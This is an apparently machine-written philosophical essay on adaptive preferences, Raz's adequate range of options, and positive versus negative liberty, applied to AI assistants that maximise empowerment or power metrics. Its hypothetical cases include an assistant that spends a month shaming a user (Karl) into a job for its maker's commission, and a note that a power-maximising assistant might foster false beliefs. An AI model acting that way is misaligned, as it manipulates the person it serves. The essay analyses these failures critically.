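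Some theorists of positive freedom accept that people can become freer by wanting less, as Stoics and Buddhist sages have tried to do. This may well bring peace of mind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that brainwashing also removes desires, and that people often come to terms with what they have been denied by pretending they never wanted it.

This is why most defenders of negative liberty speak of what a person *might* want. If $P$ is the set of everything she might want to do, it includes leaving her master, even if she has never considered it. She cannot shrink $P$ by changing her attitude, so only a change in $O$ can make her freer. Nobody can do everything in $P$, so freedom is a matter of degree, and we need a way to say how much of $P$ is open to her.

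The individual power metric is one way to correct for preferences shaped by deprivation, because it adds up a person's chances of achieving each goal she might have. Her actual goals are hard to infer, and the example of the contented slave gives Heitzig and Potham another reason to leave them out, since a slave may have learned to want only what she can get.

She also shows a danger in rewarding an assistant for satisfying people's wants, since it could succeed by leading them to want less instead of helping them get what they want. If the list of goals is fixed and every goal keeps its weight, the assistant gains nothing by talking someone out of an ambition. This does not rule out all manipulation. Heitzig and Potham accept that their assistant might encourage false beliefs about how other people will behave if this raised measured power.

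### Why better information does not solve it

Preferences adapt to what is available, and oppressive norms can shape them against a person's interests. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise AI systems that aim to match a person's preferences, arguing that most methods treat preferences as fixed and independent of other people.

An assistant that aims at what the person would want if she knew more can help when she lacks a fact, for example that the college charges no fees. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when someone's values adapt to an oppressive environment, her new preferences are no more informed or rational than her old ones. More information therefore doesn't tell the assistant which to serve. It would need to know which changes in values are legitimate, and they note that it is not obvious how to draw that line.

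They propose training assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant, which people would have to agree on. Such an assistant would not pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice, and would empower the person to make an informed decision. But it would also respect the person's values, which may have adapted to deprivation too.

A small experiment by Heitzig and Potham shows how an assistant can help someone without relying on what they want. In a simulated grid, a locked door separates a person from a green square they want to reach. The assistant does not know this goal and treats every open cell as somewhere the person might want to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. It would presumably have done the same for someone who had lived behind the door so long that they no longer cared about the other side.

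A defender of options would hope for this result, but the problem was easy because the simulated person would walk towards any goal the experimenters gave them. A real person who had stopped caring about the other side might not go through.

### One woman, three assistants

Suppose that Devi left school at twelve, as girls in her village usually do. She once wanted to be a nurse but no longer thinks about it. She sews at home, enjoys it and would like a better sewing machine. An assistant can afford either the machine or a place on a nursing course, and the only two goals on its list are to earn a living by sewing and to become a nurse. With invented numbers, and ignoring delay, her chances of success if she pursued each goal are:

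| | Living by sewing | Becoming a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| New machine | 100% | 0% |
| Place on the course | 80% | 80% |

The first assistant infers what Devi wants by listening to her, and it is 90 per cent sure that she wants to sew. If it buys the machine, the chance that she gets what she wants is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. With the course, the chance is 0.8 whichever goal she has, so the assistant buys the machine.

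The second assistant is goal-agnostic and maximises the individual power metric with $\zeta = 2$. The logarithm doesn't affect the order, so we can compare the sums. The machine scores $1^2 + 0^2 = 1$ and the course scores $0.8^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.28$. This assistant pays for the course, regardless of what Devi says about sewing.

The third assistant follows the compromise that Heitzig and Potham suggest, a halfway design that learns goals from evidence. It replaces the plain sum with an average, where $p(g)$ is its current belief that the person has goal $g$:

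$$\sum_g p(g)\, C^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

At first, each goal has a weight of one half, so the machine scores 0.5 and the course 0.64. Then the assistant asks Devi about her plans, and she says she is happy sewing. Suppose the assistant thinks that nine in ten people who wanted to sew would say this, and that six in ten people who wanted to be nurses would too, perhaps because they thought nursing was out of reach. By Bayes's rule, her answer multiplies the odds that she wants to sew by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$. If she gives the same answer in a second conversation, and the assistant treats it as independent evidence, the odds rise to 2.25 to 1 and the weight on sewing rises to 0.69. The machine now scores 0.69, and the course still scores 0.64.

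| Assistant | Machine | Course | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers what she wants | 0.90 | 0.80 | Machine |
| Goal-agnostic | 1.00 | 1.28 | Course |
| Halfway, before any evidence | 0.50 | 0.64 | Course |
| Halfway, after two conversations | 0.69 | 0.64 | Machine |

Scores are comparable only within a row. After two short conversations, the halfway assistant makes the same choice as the one that infers wants.

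The assistant has read Devi correctly. She prefers sewing, and a more accurate assistant would only have reached the same choice sooner. Her case is different from that of a woman who still wants to be a nurse but never applies because there is no course. A careful learner would know that the second woman had nothing to apply for, and would not treat her behaviour as evidence about her wishes. Careful learning doesn't help when, as in Devi's case, the wish itself has gone.

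Heitzig and Potham allow for unlearning as well as learning. If the assistant's beliefs drifted back towards equal weights, nursing would never drop out of consideration. A designer could also set a minimum weight for each goal, but in this example nursing needs a weight of more than 36 per cent for the course to win. That is a lot of weight to keep on a goal despite what the person repeatedly says. At most two goals could have that much weight at once, so the designer would have to choose which goals to protect. Nussbaum makes this kind of choice when she lists central capabilities that people should have whatever they have come to want.

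### Would she take the course?

The goal-agnostic assistant chose the course because it put Devi's chance of becoming a nurse at 80 per cent *if she wanted to*. That figure depends on a model of how people pursue their goals. In the example that Heitzig and Potham give, a person acts from habit and social norms with probability $\nu$, and otherwise chooses more or less sensibly with the goal in mind:

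$$\pi = \nu\, \pi^{\text{habit}} + (1 - \nu)\, \pi^{\text{goal}}$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability of each action. Suppose that becoming a nurse depends on one decision, whether to enrol, and that women in Devi's village by habit do not enrol in anything. If $\nu$ is one half, Devi's chance of becoming a nurse falls from 80 to 40 per cent. Sewing fits the habit, so her chance of sewing stays at 80 per cent. The course now scores $0.8^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.8$, which is less than the machine's 1. This assistant also buys the machine, although it has formed no belief about what Devi wants. The course scores higher only if $\nu$ is below one quarter.

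So deprivation can still affect the score through the model of behaviour. This may be appropriate, because if village norms would stop Devi from enrolling, a place on the course would do little for her by itself. A better assistant might look for a class closer to home, or for a neighbour who would enrol with her. Heitzig and Potham want their metric to reward this sort of help, and it would here, because anything that raised her chance of becoming a nurse would raise the score.

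But developers may have estimated $\nu$ from women who stayed at home because they no longer wanted to leave. The model would then predict how people with a goal behave from the behaviour of people who lack it. To find out how people act when they want to be nurses, developers need to know who wants to be one. A goal-agnostic assistant avoids guessing what Devi wants, but its model of behaviour may depend on somebody having correctly guessed what other people want.

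Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that behaviour alone cannot rule out even the absurd theory that people consistently try to frustrate their own preferences. They think it would help to assume that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. That assumption might explain why a busy woman overlooks a course, but we still could not tell whether a woman who ignores the course has given up wanting it or is obeying a norm.

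A model trained on local data may build in the effects of deprivation. Training it on people in many countries would help, because the data would include plenty of women who want to be nurses and succeed. But the model might then overestimate Devi's chances by missing the obstacles that deprivation has left in her village.

Klyubin's original measure avoids this choice because it doesn't depend on how people tend to behave. If Devi could physically enrol, the course adds to her empowerment, whatever the village thinks. But if she is certain to ignore the course, it adds nothing to her effective empowerment, so an assistant that maximised effective empowerment would do little to protect her from adaptation.

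Another problem arises if Devi cannot imagine herself as a nurse. The individual power metric scores each goal as if she already held it, so a goal she has never thought of counts as much as one she thinks about every day. The metric would give the assistant a reason to tell her how to enrol, but not to get her interested in nursing. In Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, the women's demands grew out of discussion, before they had clean water or a health visitor.

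### Who may call a preference adaptive?

Devi's liking for sewing may not be a symptom of deprivation. Everyone adjusts to what is possible, and a person often does well to give up a hopeless ambition for a realistic one. Elster recognised this and distinguished adaptive preferences from those formed by what he called character planning, in which someone deliberately shapes her aims to fit the limits she knows she faces.

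Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never explains the difference satisfactorily. The difference cannot just be that adaptation is unconscious, because hunger is too, and nobody thinks hunger threatens our autonomy. The person's approval of her own preference is not enough either. Colburn borrows the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who has grown up to believe in obeying her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she did not have such disobedient wants. Here it seems we should distrust her disapproval.

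Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. The fox presumably could not go on thinking the grapes were sour if he saw that he thought so only because they were out of reach. Someone who plans her character, by contrast, knows why her aims have changed.

This is a plausible account of the difference, but an assistant would find it hard to apply. Two women might have the same options and both sew every evening, one by plan and the other because of covert influence, and their options and behaviour need not show which is which. Colburn's account also implies that the person affected cannot recognise the influence while it lasts. Somebody else would have to identify it, and Berlin thought tyrants justified coercion by claiming to know people's real wishes better than the people themselves did.

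The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational and worth acting on. On his view, this depends on how the person herself appraises the preference, not simply on whether it arose from limited options. If Devi thinks about her life, including the school she left, and still prefers sewing, the machine is the better gift. This view has the advantage of leaving the judgement to her. But the obedient wife is a difficult case for it, because her upbringing also shaped the standards by which she appraises her wants.

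Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about women and development, warns against assuming that deprived people lack agency. Many of them understand their interests well and are making the best of bad options. A woman who eats after everyone else may know she needs more food but have decided that she needs the support of her husband's family more. Khader criticizes only preferences that are incompatible with basic flourishing, formed in conditions hostile to it, and that we would expect the person to change in better conditions. Even then, she thinks outsiders should raise their doubts with the person and not simply overrule her.

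Khader's warning supports offering options. If Devi sews because it is the best arrangement available to her, she may choose differently when she is offered something better, and nobody has to decide whether there is anything wrong with her preferences. In that case, an assistant would be wrong to infer from her sewing that she wants to stay at home.

But an extra option is neutral only if Devi doesn't have to give up something she wants for it. The goal-agnostic assistant refused her the machine she asked for and paid for a course she hadn't mentioned, based on a calculation that gave no weight to what she said. An aid worker who did the same would be open to Khader's criticism. If the assistant could afford both, or could hold a place on the course while Devi thought about it, the objection would mostly disappear. If it can afford only one, it should probably explain the course to her and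 ask what she wants. But once it gives weight to her answer, it has adopted the halfway design, and two conversations may be enough to close the option it was meant to protect.

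## Does autonomy call for more options or for enough good ones?

Nobody can keep every possible goal open for Devi, so somebody has to decide which ones are worth protecting. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that the same is true of options in general, and that people need enough good options to live autonomously, not as many as possible. If he is right, an assistant that cares about people's autonomy may at some point have no reason to add more options.

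### The pit and the island

Raz thinks of autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. Davradou and Wood (2000) summarise his account in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*. Autonomy, on this account, has three conditions: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means that nobody is coercing or manipulating the person. Raz explains what an adequate range is by describing two people who lack one.

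The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole where he will spend the rest of his life. He has food and is not in pain, but he can hardly move. He can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman lives on a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity, and she never has time to think about anything else.

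The man has only trivial choices. The woman makes very important ones, but all of them are about staying alive. Raz concludes that people need a mix of small everyday choices and choices that shape their lives for years, and that they should not have to spend most of their time protecting the life they have.

Counting the man's options does not show what is wrong with his situation in the pit. If his three choices are independent and a model of the world records all of them, he can bring about eight results, which is 3 bits of empowerment. A person in a hallway with doors to four useful rooms has only 2 bits.

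Raz thinks the variety of options matters more than their number. A buyer has a real choice between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs, but hardly any among hundreds of identical houses on identical plots. For Raz, an adequate range of options lets people exercise, throughout their lives, all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to exercise, such as moving about, using their senses and imagination, feeling affection and occupying their minds. It must also let them decline to develop any of these capacities.

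Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, doubts that this test is demanding enough. An Old Order Amish community seems to pass because it gives its members ways to move, think, imagine and love, but Wall thinks it clearly fails to give them an adequate range of options. A longer list of drives might fix this. Wall's more serious worry is that the test is based on what all human beings share, while people also need options that suit them individually.

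### Do bad options count?

Raz also holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of the good. Freely choosing a cruel life does not make that life any better. So respect for autonomy gives us no reason to provide worthless or wicked options, and people lose nothing of value if those options disappear. It does give us a reason to provide several acceptable ones, because someone with only one way to avoid doing wrong would be in much the same position as the Hounded Woman, with no choice if she wanted to remain decent.

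Requiring good options avoids the problem that dismal options raise a simple count, but it may go too far. The chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that Raz's claims about the good and about bad options are too strong. Wall agrees with Raz about pointless activities, such as counting pebbles on a beach, but disagrees about some immoral ones. His example is Bernard Williams's version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is wrong, but painting is worth doing, and a man who has given his life to art has an interest in being able to go. Wall doesn't infer that Gauguin has a *claim* to the option, because other people's interests may defeat it.

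Gauguin's case shows that one option can be good in some ways and bad in others. An assistant that removed every option involving some wrong would also remove a lot of what people value. Raz's principle works much better for options with no merit.

### Is there a point where options are enough?

Raz's test asks whether a range is adequate, so it seems to set a threshold. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, reconstructs the argument that he finds in Raz and the philosopher Michael Blake:

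1. Governments and other institutions have a central duty to promote people's autonomy.
2. Either nothing besides autonomy makes freedom of choice valuable, or institutions have no relevant duty besides promoting autonomy.
3. Autonomy requires an adequate range of options. Options beyond that range don't improve it, and are more likely to reduce it.
4. So institutions should secure an adequate range for everyone, but have no duty to add options beyond it.

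Raz told Schmidt that he endorsed the argument in this form. The argument is about institutions, but an assistant that exists to support people's autonomy could reason the same way.

Even if everyone already had an adequate range of options, defenders of the threshold could still want to offer a newly discovered treatment for vertigo, because it would help people with vertigo. They deny only that the treatment would also be good simply because it adds an option.

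Schmidt rejects the second premise because people value choice for other reasons, including learning what they like and getting what they want. He also rejects the third. Suppose a woman's passion is dancing, and this desire is her own and not the result of manipulation, but she can't earn a living from it. If she wins the lottery, she can dance all day. Her desires are no more autonomous than before, but she is better able to lead the life she has chosen.

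A defender of Raz can reply that a dancer who could not afford to dance never had an adequate range of options. That is fair, but it makes adequacy depend on what a person cares about. Wall argues for this with the example of a man who has built his life around a family farm. If the market destroys small farms, he may have many other jobs to choose from and still lack an option he needs. Wall calls these vital options, and he quotes Raz as saying that people who cannot carry on with their deepest commitments cannot have the life they chose. So each person may have a threshold for adequate options, but it is hard to believe that the threshold is the same for everybody.

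Wall also doubts that we should stop adding options once someone has an adequate range. Suppose Henry has such a range, and we can give him a further option that would interest him without tempting or confusing him. If we care about his autonomy, we have a reason to provide it. This seems right, but the reason depends on the option's appeal to Henry. An option that didn't interest him would not give us the same reason, so the example supports improving his options more than increasing their number.

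Schmidt's most persuasive argument against a threshold is historical. Someone in northern Europe in 1982 might well have thought that people there had enough choice. Since then life expectancy and incomes have risen, and social norms have opened up, especially for women and gay people. Few of us would now say that the level of choice in 1982 was sufficient, so we should distrust the same claim about today's level. A follower of Raz might answer that gay people in 1982 lacked a particular and very important option, the chance to live openly with a partner, so their range of options was not adequate. That is true, but people at the time often failed to see it. Even if a threshold exists, the example is a good reason to be cautious about announcing that it has been reached.

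### What could be wrong with one more option?

Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who doubted that freedom is valuable as such) argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?*, first published in 1982, that an extra option can make a person worse off. Choosing takes time and effort, and people become responsible for whatever they could have changed. Economists often assume otherwise, because a person can ignore an option they don't want.

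Suppose a new prenatal test can detect a disability. Before the test existed, parents didn't choose whether to have a disabled child. Now parents who get a positive result have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy, and they can't go back to having no decision to make. Course notes from a Pomona College class on Dworkin's essay add that these parents will face social pressure both to continue the pregnancy and to end it. Other people may also find it easier to say that the parents chose to have the child and should therefore bear the costs.

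Sen pointed out that going without food is a different act when a person could have eaten. Having a disabled child is likewise a different act when a person could have avoided it, but in this case the unused option exposes the parent to blame instead of adding meaning to the act. Anyone who accepts Sen's argument that unused options can benefit people should probably also accept that they can harm them.

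The evidence that long menus discourage people from choosing, which might justify shorter ones, is mixed. In a famous experiment reported by the magazine Reason (2004), shoppers at a Californian supermarket could taste either six jams or twenty-four. Thirty per cent of those offered six bought a jar, compared with 3 per cent of those offered twenty-four. But according to Schmidt, a later analysis of 50 studies found an average effect of almost zero, as larger menus helped in some studies and hurt in others. A 2015 review found that the effect depends on factors such as how hard the decision is, how complex the menu is, and whether people already know what they like.

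So the evidence does not support a general rule that having many options is bad. But most of these studies concern shopping, where people aren't blamed for a poor choice, so they provide little evidence about responsibility and pressure, the more serious part of Dworkin's case. His argument is weaker as an objection to choice across a whole society. Schmidt notes that Dworkin only set out to show that more choice is not *necessarily* better, and a person who faces one painful decision can still have a better life for having many options.

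Wall also worries about options that people find hard to refuse, which he calls enticing options. His extreme example is the Sirens' song in the story of Ulysses. Adding such an option gives people more to choose from but may lead them away from plans they care about. Some people also want to close options, like the protesters who were tied to a tree. Marriage restricts what a couple can do later, but Wall points out that a marriage between equals need not leave them with too few options.

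### Why keep an option nobody seems to want?

The best reply to Raz is Ian Carter's account of why freedom matters, which is separate from his proposal to measure freedom physically. Carter compares freedom to money, which we want partly for things we already plan to buy and partly for whatever we later turn out to want. Freedom likewise has non-specific value, because we can't say in advance which options will matter.

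Schmidt supports this with the finding that people underestimate how much their preferences will change. He adds that people often learn what is worth doing by watching others try it, so an option may be valuable even to people who never take it.

Some arithmetic shows how strong the point can be. Suppose an assistant is 95 per cent sure, about each of twenty options, that a woman will never want it. It would be reasonable to remove any one of them. But if the twenty judgements are independent, the chance that she will want at least one of them is

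$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

An assistant that removed all twenty would therefore probably remove something she would want.

However, the calculation assumes that the assistant's mistakes are independent of each other. If the twenty options are the same chair in twenty colours, the assistant is making one judgement, that colour doesn't matter to her, and the chance that it is wrong is close to 5 per cent. Our ignorance is therefore a much stronger reason to add options that differ, which Raz also wanted, than to add similar ones.

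Carter's argument also doesn't show that freedom matters more than what we give up to provide it. Money has non-specific value, but someone with a billion dollars has little use for another thousand. Schmidt accepts that the value of extra choice may decline, although he thinks rich societies are nowhere near the point where it has none. And we aren't equally ignorant about everything, since we can be nearly certain that the Man in the Pit won't benefit from being able to scratch his other ear.

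Carter does establish that anyone who decides what is enough may be wrong about it. A threshold should therefore include a margin for options whose value nobody has yet noticed. Raz could accept this without agreeing that more options are always better.

### Is saying no worth something?

The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that choosing from more options makes a person more widely active. Someone who chooses one option from ten makes one thing happen and nine things not happen. Someone with only one option may do the same thing but has turned nothing down. Hurka thinks the first person's choice is therefore an achievement, even if she knew from the beginning what she would pick.

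Wall's account explains why a person may miss having options she would not have chosen, which Carter's argument does not explain. Wall describes a person who thinks carefully about several options and picks the best, then learns that it was the only one available. More options would not have changed her decision, but she would probably feel that something had been missing. Contrary to Raz, Wall also gives bad options a modest role, suggesting that deliberately turning down something worthless in favour of something good may add to a person's autonomy, at least when her other options are good.

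Hurka's argument is less convincing as a reason for long menus. If each rejected option counts equally, choosing a pen from a catalogue of a thousand involves far more agency than choosing between two careers, which is absurd. People also don't reject options they never considered. Someone who picks the first pen on the page deserves no credit for turning down the other 999. So the argument gives an assistant a reason to offer alternatives that a person will weigh, and few people will weigh more than a handful.

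### Treating a violinist's hand

Rosa is a violinist with a painful left hand. Her doctor mentions an operation that would bring lasting relief but might reduce her fine control of her fingers, injections that would help for a few months, and a splint with exercises that would help slowly and only partly. She asks an AI assistant what other options she has.

A maximising assistant looks for as many options as it can. It finds the same operation at thirty clinics, a dozen makes of splint, several supplements that do nothing, and a trial of a new operation that is much less likely to affect the fingers. A satisficing assistant stops when the options are good enough. It adds nothing to the doctor's three treatments, because they are quite different from each other and each is a reasonable choice for most people.

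| Addition to Rosa's menu | Count of options | Raz's adequate range | Carter's argument from ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same operation at thirty clinics | thirty more | little or nothing | a little, as one clinic may suit her for some unknown reason |
| Supplements that do nothing | several more | nothing | almost nothing |
| The trial | one more | essential, if she needs to go on playing | worth including even if nobody knows why she might want it |

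The maximising assistant found the trial that the satisficing assistant missed, so ignorance is a reason to prefer the longer list here. But the maximising assistant's objective gives the trial no more weight than another make of splint, and Rosa may never notice the trial on the list.

If the satisficing assistant learns that Rosa is a violinist, it should conclude that the doctor's menu is not adequate for her, because none of the three treatments offers lasting relief without a risk to her playing. It should then keep looking until it finds the trial, which gives her a short menu containing the option that matters most. Adequacy therefore seems to be the better aim when the assistant knows what the person is committed to, and a wide search the better one when it doesn't. Since Rosa can tell the assistant what she does for a living, it has little reason not to ask.

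Heitzig and Potham's assistant would stop adding treatments to the list because Rosa could pick the wrong one by mistake, which is a different reason from Raz's. If Rosa never made mistakes, their assistant would keep adding treatments indefinitely, while Raz's argument would still allow an assistant to stop. If she often made mistakes, their assistant would offer fewer treatments, but its reasoning would not require the remaining ones to be worth having. A short list that their assistant accepts may therefore resemble the pit by Raz's standard.

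Shortening a menu to prevent mistakes also raises a question about Rosa's independence. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch finds that even the best cases of nudging, which means steering people by changing how options are presented to them, are in tension with autonomy. If the assistant silently drops a treatment because it expects Rosa to choose badly, it is doing more than nudging. Schmidt describes a way to avoid most of this problem. A person facing hundreds of healthcare plans is freer if she can *choose* to have an expert pick out a few good ones, because she can still go through the whole list herself. Some of Dworkin's burden remains, since she is now responsible for having trusted the expert, but it is much lighter.

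### Who decides which options are good?

An assistant that offers Rosa enough good treatments has to judge which treatments are good. This is fairly uncontroversial in medicine, but more troubling when the assistant is helping someone choose a career, a religion or a way of bringing up children. Raz accepted perfectionism, the view that governments may promote good ways of living and discourage bad ones. An assistant that followed him could be accused of imposing its own idea of a good life, which goal-agnostic assistance was supposed to avoid.

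The charge rests partly on a misunderstanding of Raz, who thought that there are many worthwhile ways to live, that nobody can combine all of them, and that we often can't rank one above another. An assistant could therefore leave out a fraudulent investment scheme without deciding whether Rosa would do better as a soloist or a teacher.

Raz's main answer is his version of John Stuart Mill's harm principle. A government may use coercion only to prevent harm, including harm to people's autonomy. It may subsidise good options and discourage worthless ones, but it may not force people out of a worthless life that harms nobody else. He argues that coercion is too blunt for this, since a prison sentence removes almost every other option along with the bad one. Coercion also violates the condition of independence by subjecting one person to another's will.

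Subsidies have this problem too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a government that pays to encourage a variety of genuine options has to raise taxes, and the people it taxes might have preferred to spend the money differently. Raz can reply that people have a duty to help provide each other with the conditions of autonomy, so failing to contribute harms those who go without. That may justify taxing the rich to pay for Devi's course, but it does not justify refusing her the sewing machine for the sake of options she doesn't want.

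The harm principle would stop an assistant from forcing Rosa to have the operation, or from preventing her from taking a useless supplement. It is much less clear about what the assistant may leave unsaid. For Raz, a government that withholds a subsidy still leaves the option open to anyone who wants it. But an option that Rosa never hears about is hardly open to her. Schmidt makes a similar point about Amazon, which sells about 75 million products in the United States. He thinks that if shoppers had to click through them one by one, they would clearly have much less freedom of choice, even though no products had been removed.

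An assistant that follows Raz should therefore recommend the better options without hiding the others. It can list the three treatments and the trial first, and say that it thinks the supplements are useless, while still letting Rosa see them. This burdens her very little and lets her correct the assistant if it has misjudged something.

When many people use one assistant, what it leaves out can affect which options exist. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, point out that AI can affect people's autonomy indirectly, by changing which ways of living are available to them. If an assistant stops mentioning small clinics to a million patients, some of those clinics will close, including to patients who never used the assistant. A principle that limits only coercion would allow this, because no one was coerced, but Raz's requirement of an adequate range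 of options would not be met for anyone who needed something only the closed clinics offered.

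## Is freedom having options or governing oneself?

Independence, one of Raz's conditions for autonomy, concerns how a person comes to choose, not how many options she has. Rosa could have four good treatments available and pick one only because somebody had frightened her into it. Charles Taylor thought that any account of freedom based only on open options would miss cases like this. His essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* (reprinted 1985) distinguishes two ways of thinking about freedom.

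### Opportunity and exercise

Taylor distinguishes an opportunity concept of freedom, on which freedom consists in the options open to us whether or not we use them, from an exercise concept, on which people are free only to the extent that they have shaped their own lives. *Charles Taylor Against The Negative Sense Of Freedom* (Askland) quotes his examples of people who are unfree in the exercise sense. One has never considered what he could become. Another is too afraid to break a norm that he has absorbed from others but that doesn't really reflect him. Giving either of them more options might not make him any freer in this sense.

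A smoker who drives to the tobacconist is free on an opportunity concept of freedom, because other roads are open to her, but unfree on an exercise concept, because her craving is making her miss an appointment.

Taylor argues that some of our desires are obstacles to us, in that we could lose them without losing anything of who we are. If we can recognise some desires like this, there may be others we haven't noticed. So he denies that each person is always the final authority on what her freedom consists in. This is a good argument that people can be wrong about their own desires, but it doesn't show that anyone else can judge them better.

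Askland objects that Taylor turns political freedom into a branch of psychology. The right to vote looks like a simple freedom, but on Taylor's account we would also have to ask whether voters feel that voting is futile, or are deceiving themselves about what it achieves. The objection is fair when the question is what a constitution should guarantee. It has less force when the account is applied to an AI assistant, which deals with one person's decisions.

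The philosopher Eric Nelson doubts that the two concepts are distinct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument, if I have the means to do something, want to do it, and have no conflicting desire, then I do it. Exercising freedom is just what happens when no obstacles remain, internal or external. If Nelson is right, a measure of options could account for the smoker by counting her craving as an obstacle.

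Klyubin's measure doesn't do this, since she could physically drive to either place, which gives her 1 bit. The individual power metric can, because it depends on how a person would behave if she had each goal. Suppose that her only possible goals are reaching the appointment and reaching the tobacconist, and that the craving takes over nine times in ten whatever her goal is. Her chance of success is 1 for the tobacconist and 0.1 for the appointment. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discount for delay, her power is

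$$\log_2(1^2 + 0.1^2) \approx 0.01 \text{ bits}$$

Without the craving, her power would be 1 bit. An assistant that maximised this metric would therefore try to help her resist. It would gain nothing by blocking the road to the tobacconist, because then she could reach only the appointment, and her power would be 0 bits. So a goal-agnostic assistant could help with self-control without deciding that keeping appointments is better than smoking.

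However, the result depends on the designer modelling the cigarettes as a habit that overrides her goals. If the designer had modelled her as someone who simply wants to smoke, she would already have 1 bit and need no help. A designer who modelled a devout person's prayers as a compulsion would build an assistant that tried to cure them of praying. Whoever builds the model still has to answer Taylor's question of which desires are obstacles.

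### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggests a way for the person herself to answer this question. Sider explains Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A person's will is whichever desire moves her to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will.

Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's example of an unwilling addict, who takes a drug but wants his desire not to take it to win. He can say that the force that moves him is not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may also have conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins. For Frankfurt, people have freedom of the will when they bring their will into line with their second-order volitions. The smoker doesn't have it, because she longs to be free of the craving that moves her.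 Another driver might take the same route, with the same roads open to her, and be content to be a smoker.

Frankfurt's account is more useful to an assistant than Taylor's, because the assistant can ask the smoker whether she wants to be moved by the craving. But second-order volitions can have a bad history too, as with the wife whose upbringing taught her to disapprove of her disobedient wants. An assistant could also end the smoker's conflict by persuading her that smoking is part of who she is. Her will would then match her second-order volition, but she would have no more control over her life than before. Frankfurt's wording suggests he would not be satisfied with this, since he says a person can also lack freedom of the will when the match is "only a happy chance". Still, we can't detect the problem by looking only at what she wants now.

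### Four job offers

Suppose Ines, Karl and Lena have the same four job offers and can accept any of them. Ines thinks it over and becomes a teacher, as anyone who knew her convictions would have predicted. Karl becomes a teacher because his AI assistant has spent a month making him ashamed of wanting anything else. The assistant's maker earns a commission from the school. Lena asks a chatbot which job to take without telling it anything about herself, and accepts its answer, which was equally likely to be any of the four.

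| | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Individual power, $\zeta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, who decides for herself | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Karl, whose assistant manipulates him | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Lena, who lets a chatbot decide | 2 bits | 2 bits | −2 bits |

The table assumes that the four jobs are the only possible goals. All three people have the same empowerment because each could have accepted any offer. Effective empowerment depends on how unpredictable a person's actual choice is. Anyone who knows Ines's convictions can predict what she will do, and anyone who knows Karl's assistant can predict what he will do, but nobody can predict what Lena will do, so she scores highest. Predictability may be a reasonable guide to when an assistant should finish a line of code, but a person who acts on settled convictions is predictable because she governs herself.

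The individual power metric does better. Whatever job Lena wanted, she would have only one chance in four of getting it, so she scores as badly as a person whose doors lead to random rooms. If she had told the chatbot that she wanted to teach, and it had named the teaching job, she would score 2 bits. That seems right, because she would have delegated only the search.

But the metric doesn't distinguish Karl from Ines. It measures how likely Karl would be to achieve each goal *if he had it*, whereas the assistant changed which goal he has. The same would be true of Lena if she asked the chatbot what to want and then pursued that efficiently. The metric neither rewards nor penalizes manipulating Karl, so if the assistant's maker adds a second objective, such as earning commissions, the assistant can manipulate him to meet it without lowering its score on the metric.

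Insisting that Karl and Lena make the final decision would not help, because they already do. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how people work with language models, likewise argues that a person's final choice about whether to use text or other AI output doesn't by itself give her control over the action the output carries out.

### How self-mastery becomes coercion

An assistant could aim directly at self-government instead of options. Berlin's objection to positive liberty is a warning about where this can lead. His argument, with one step made explicit by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, goes like this:

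1. I want to be my own master and act on my own purposes.
2. I can be a slave to my passions as well as to other people, so there seem to be two selves in me, one that should rule and one that should obey.
3. The self that should rule is my "higher" or "real" self, which is rational and looks to the long run.
4. Some people are more rational than I am, so they may know better than I do what my real self wants.
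5. When they force me to do it, they are carrying out my own will, so I am still free.

Some writers go further and identify the real self with a nation, a church or a class. That group's leaders can then claim to be freeing people whom they oppress.

Berlin thinks coercion can sometimes be justified for the sake of justice or public health, and that forcing someone to do what is good for him may even widen his liberty. He objects to equating what a person would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses, which he calls a "monstrous impersonation". Anyone who accepts this equation can deny that the person was coerced, and so avoid having to justify the coercion.

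Berlin's example of a dangerous formula comes from the liberal philosopher T. H. Green, who in 1881 described true freedom as "the maximum of power" for everyone to make the best of themselves. Berlin thought Green was a genuine liberal but that many tyrants could use his words. Heitzig and Potham's objective keeps Green's idea of power but drops his idea of the best, which is what worried Berlin.

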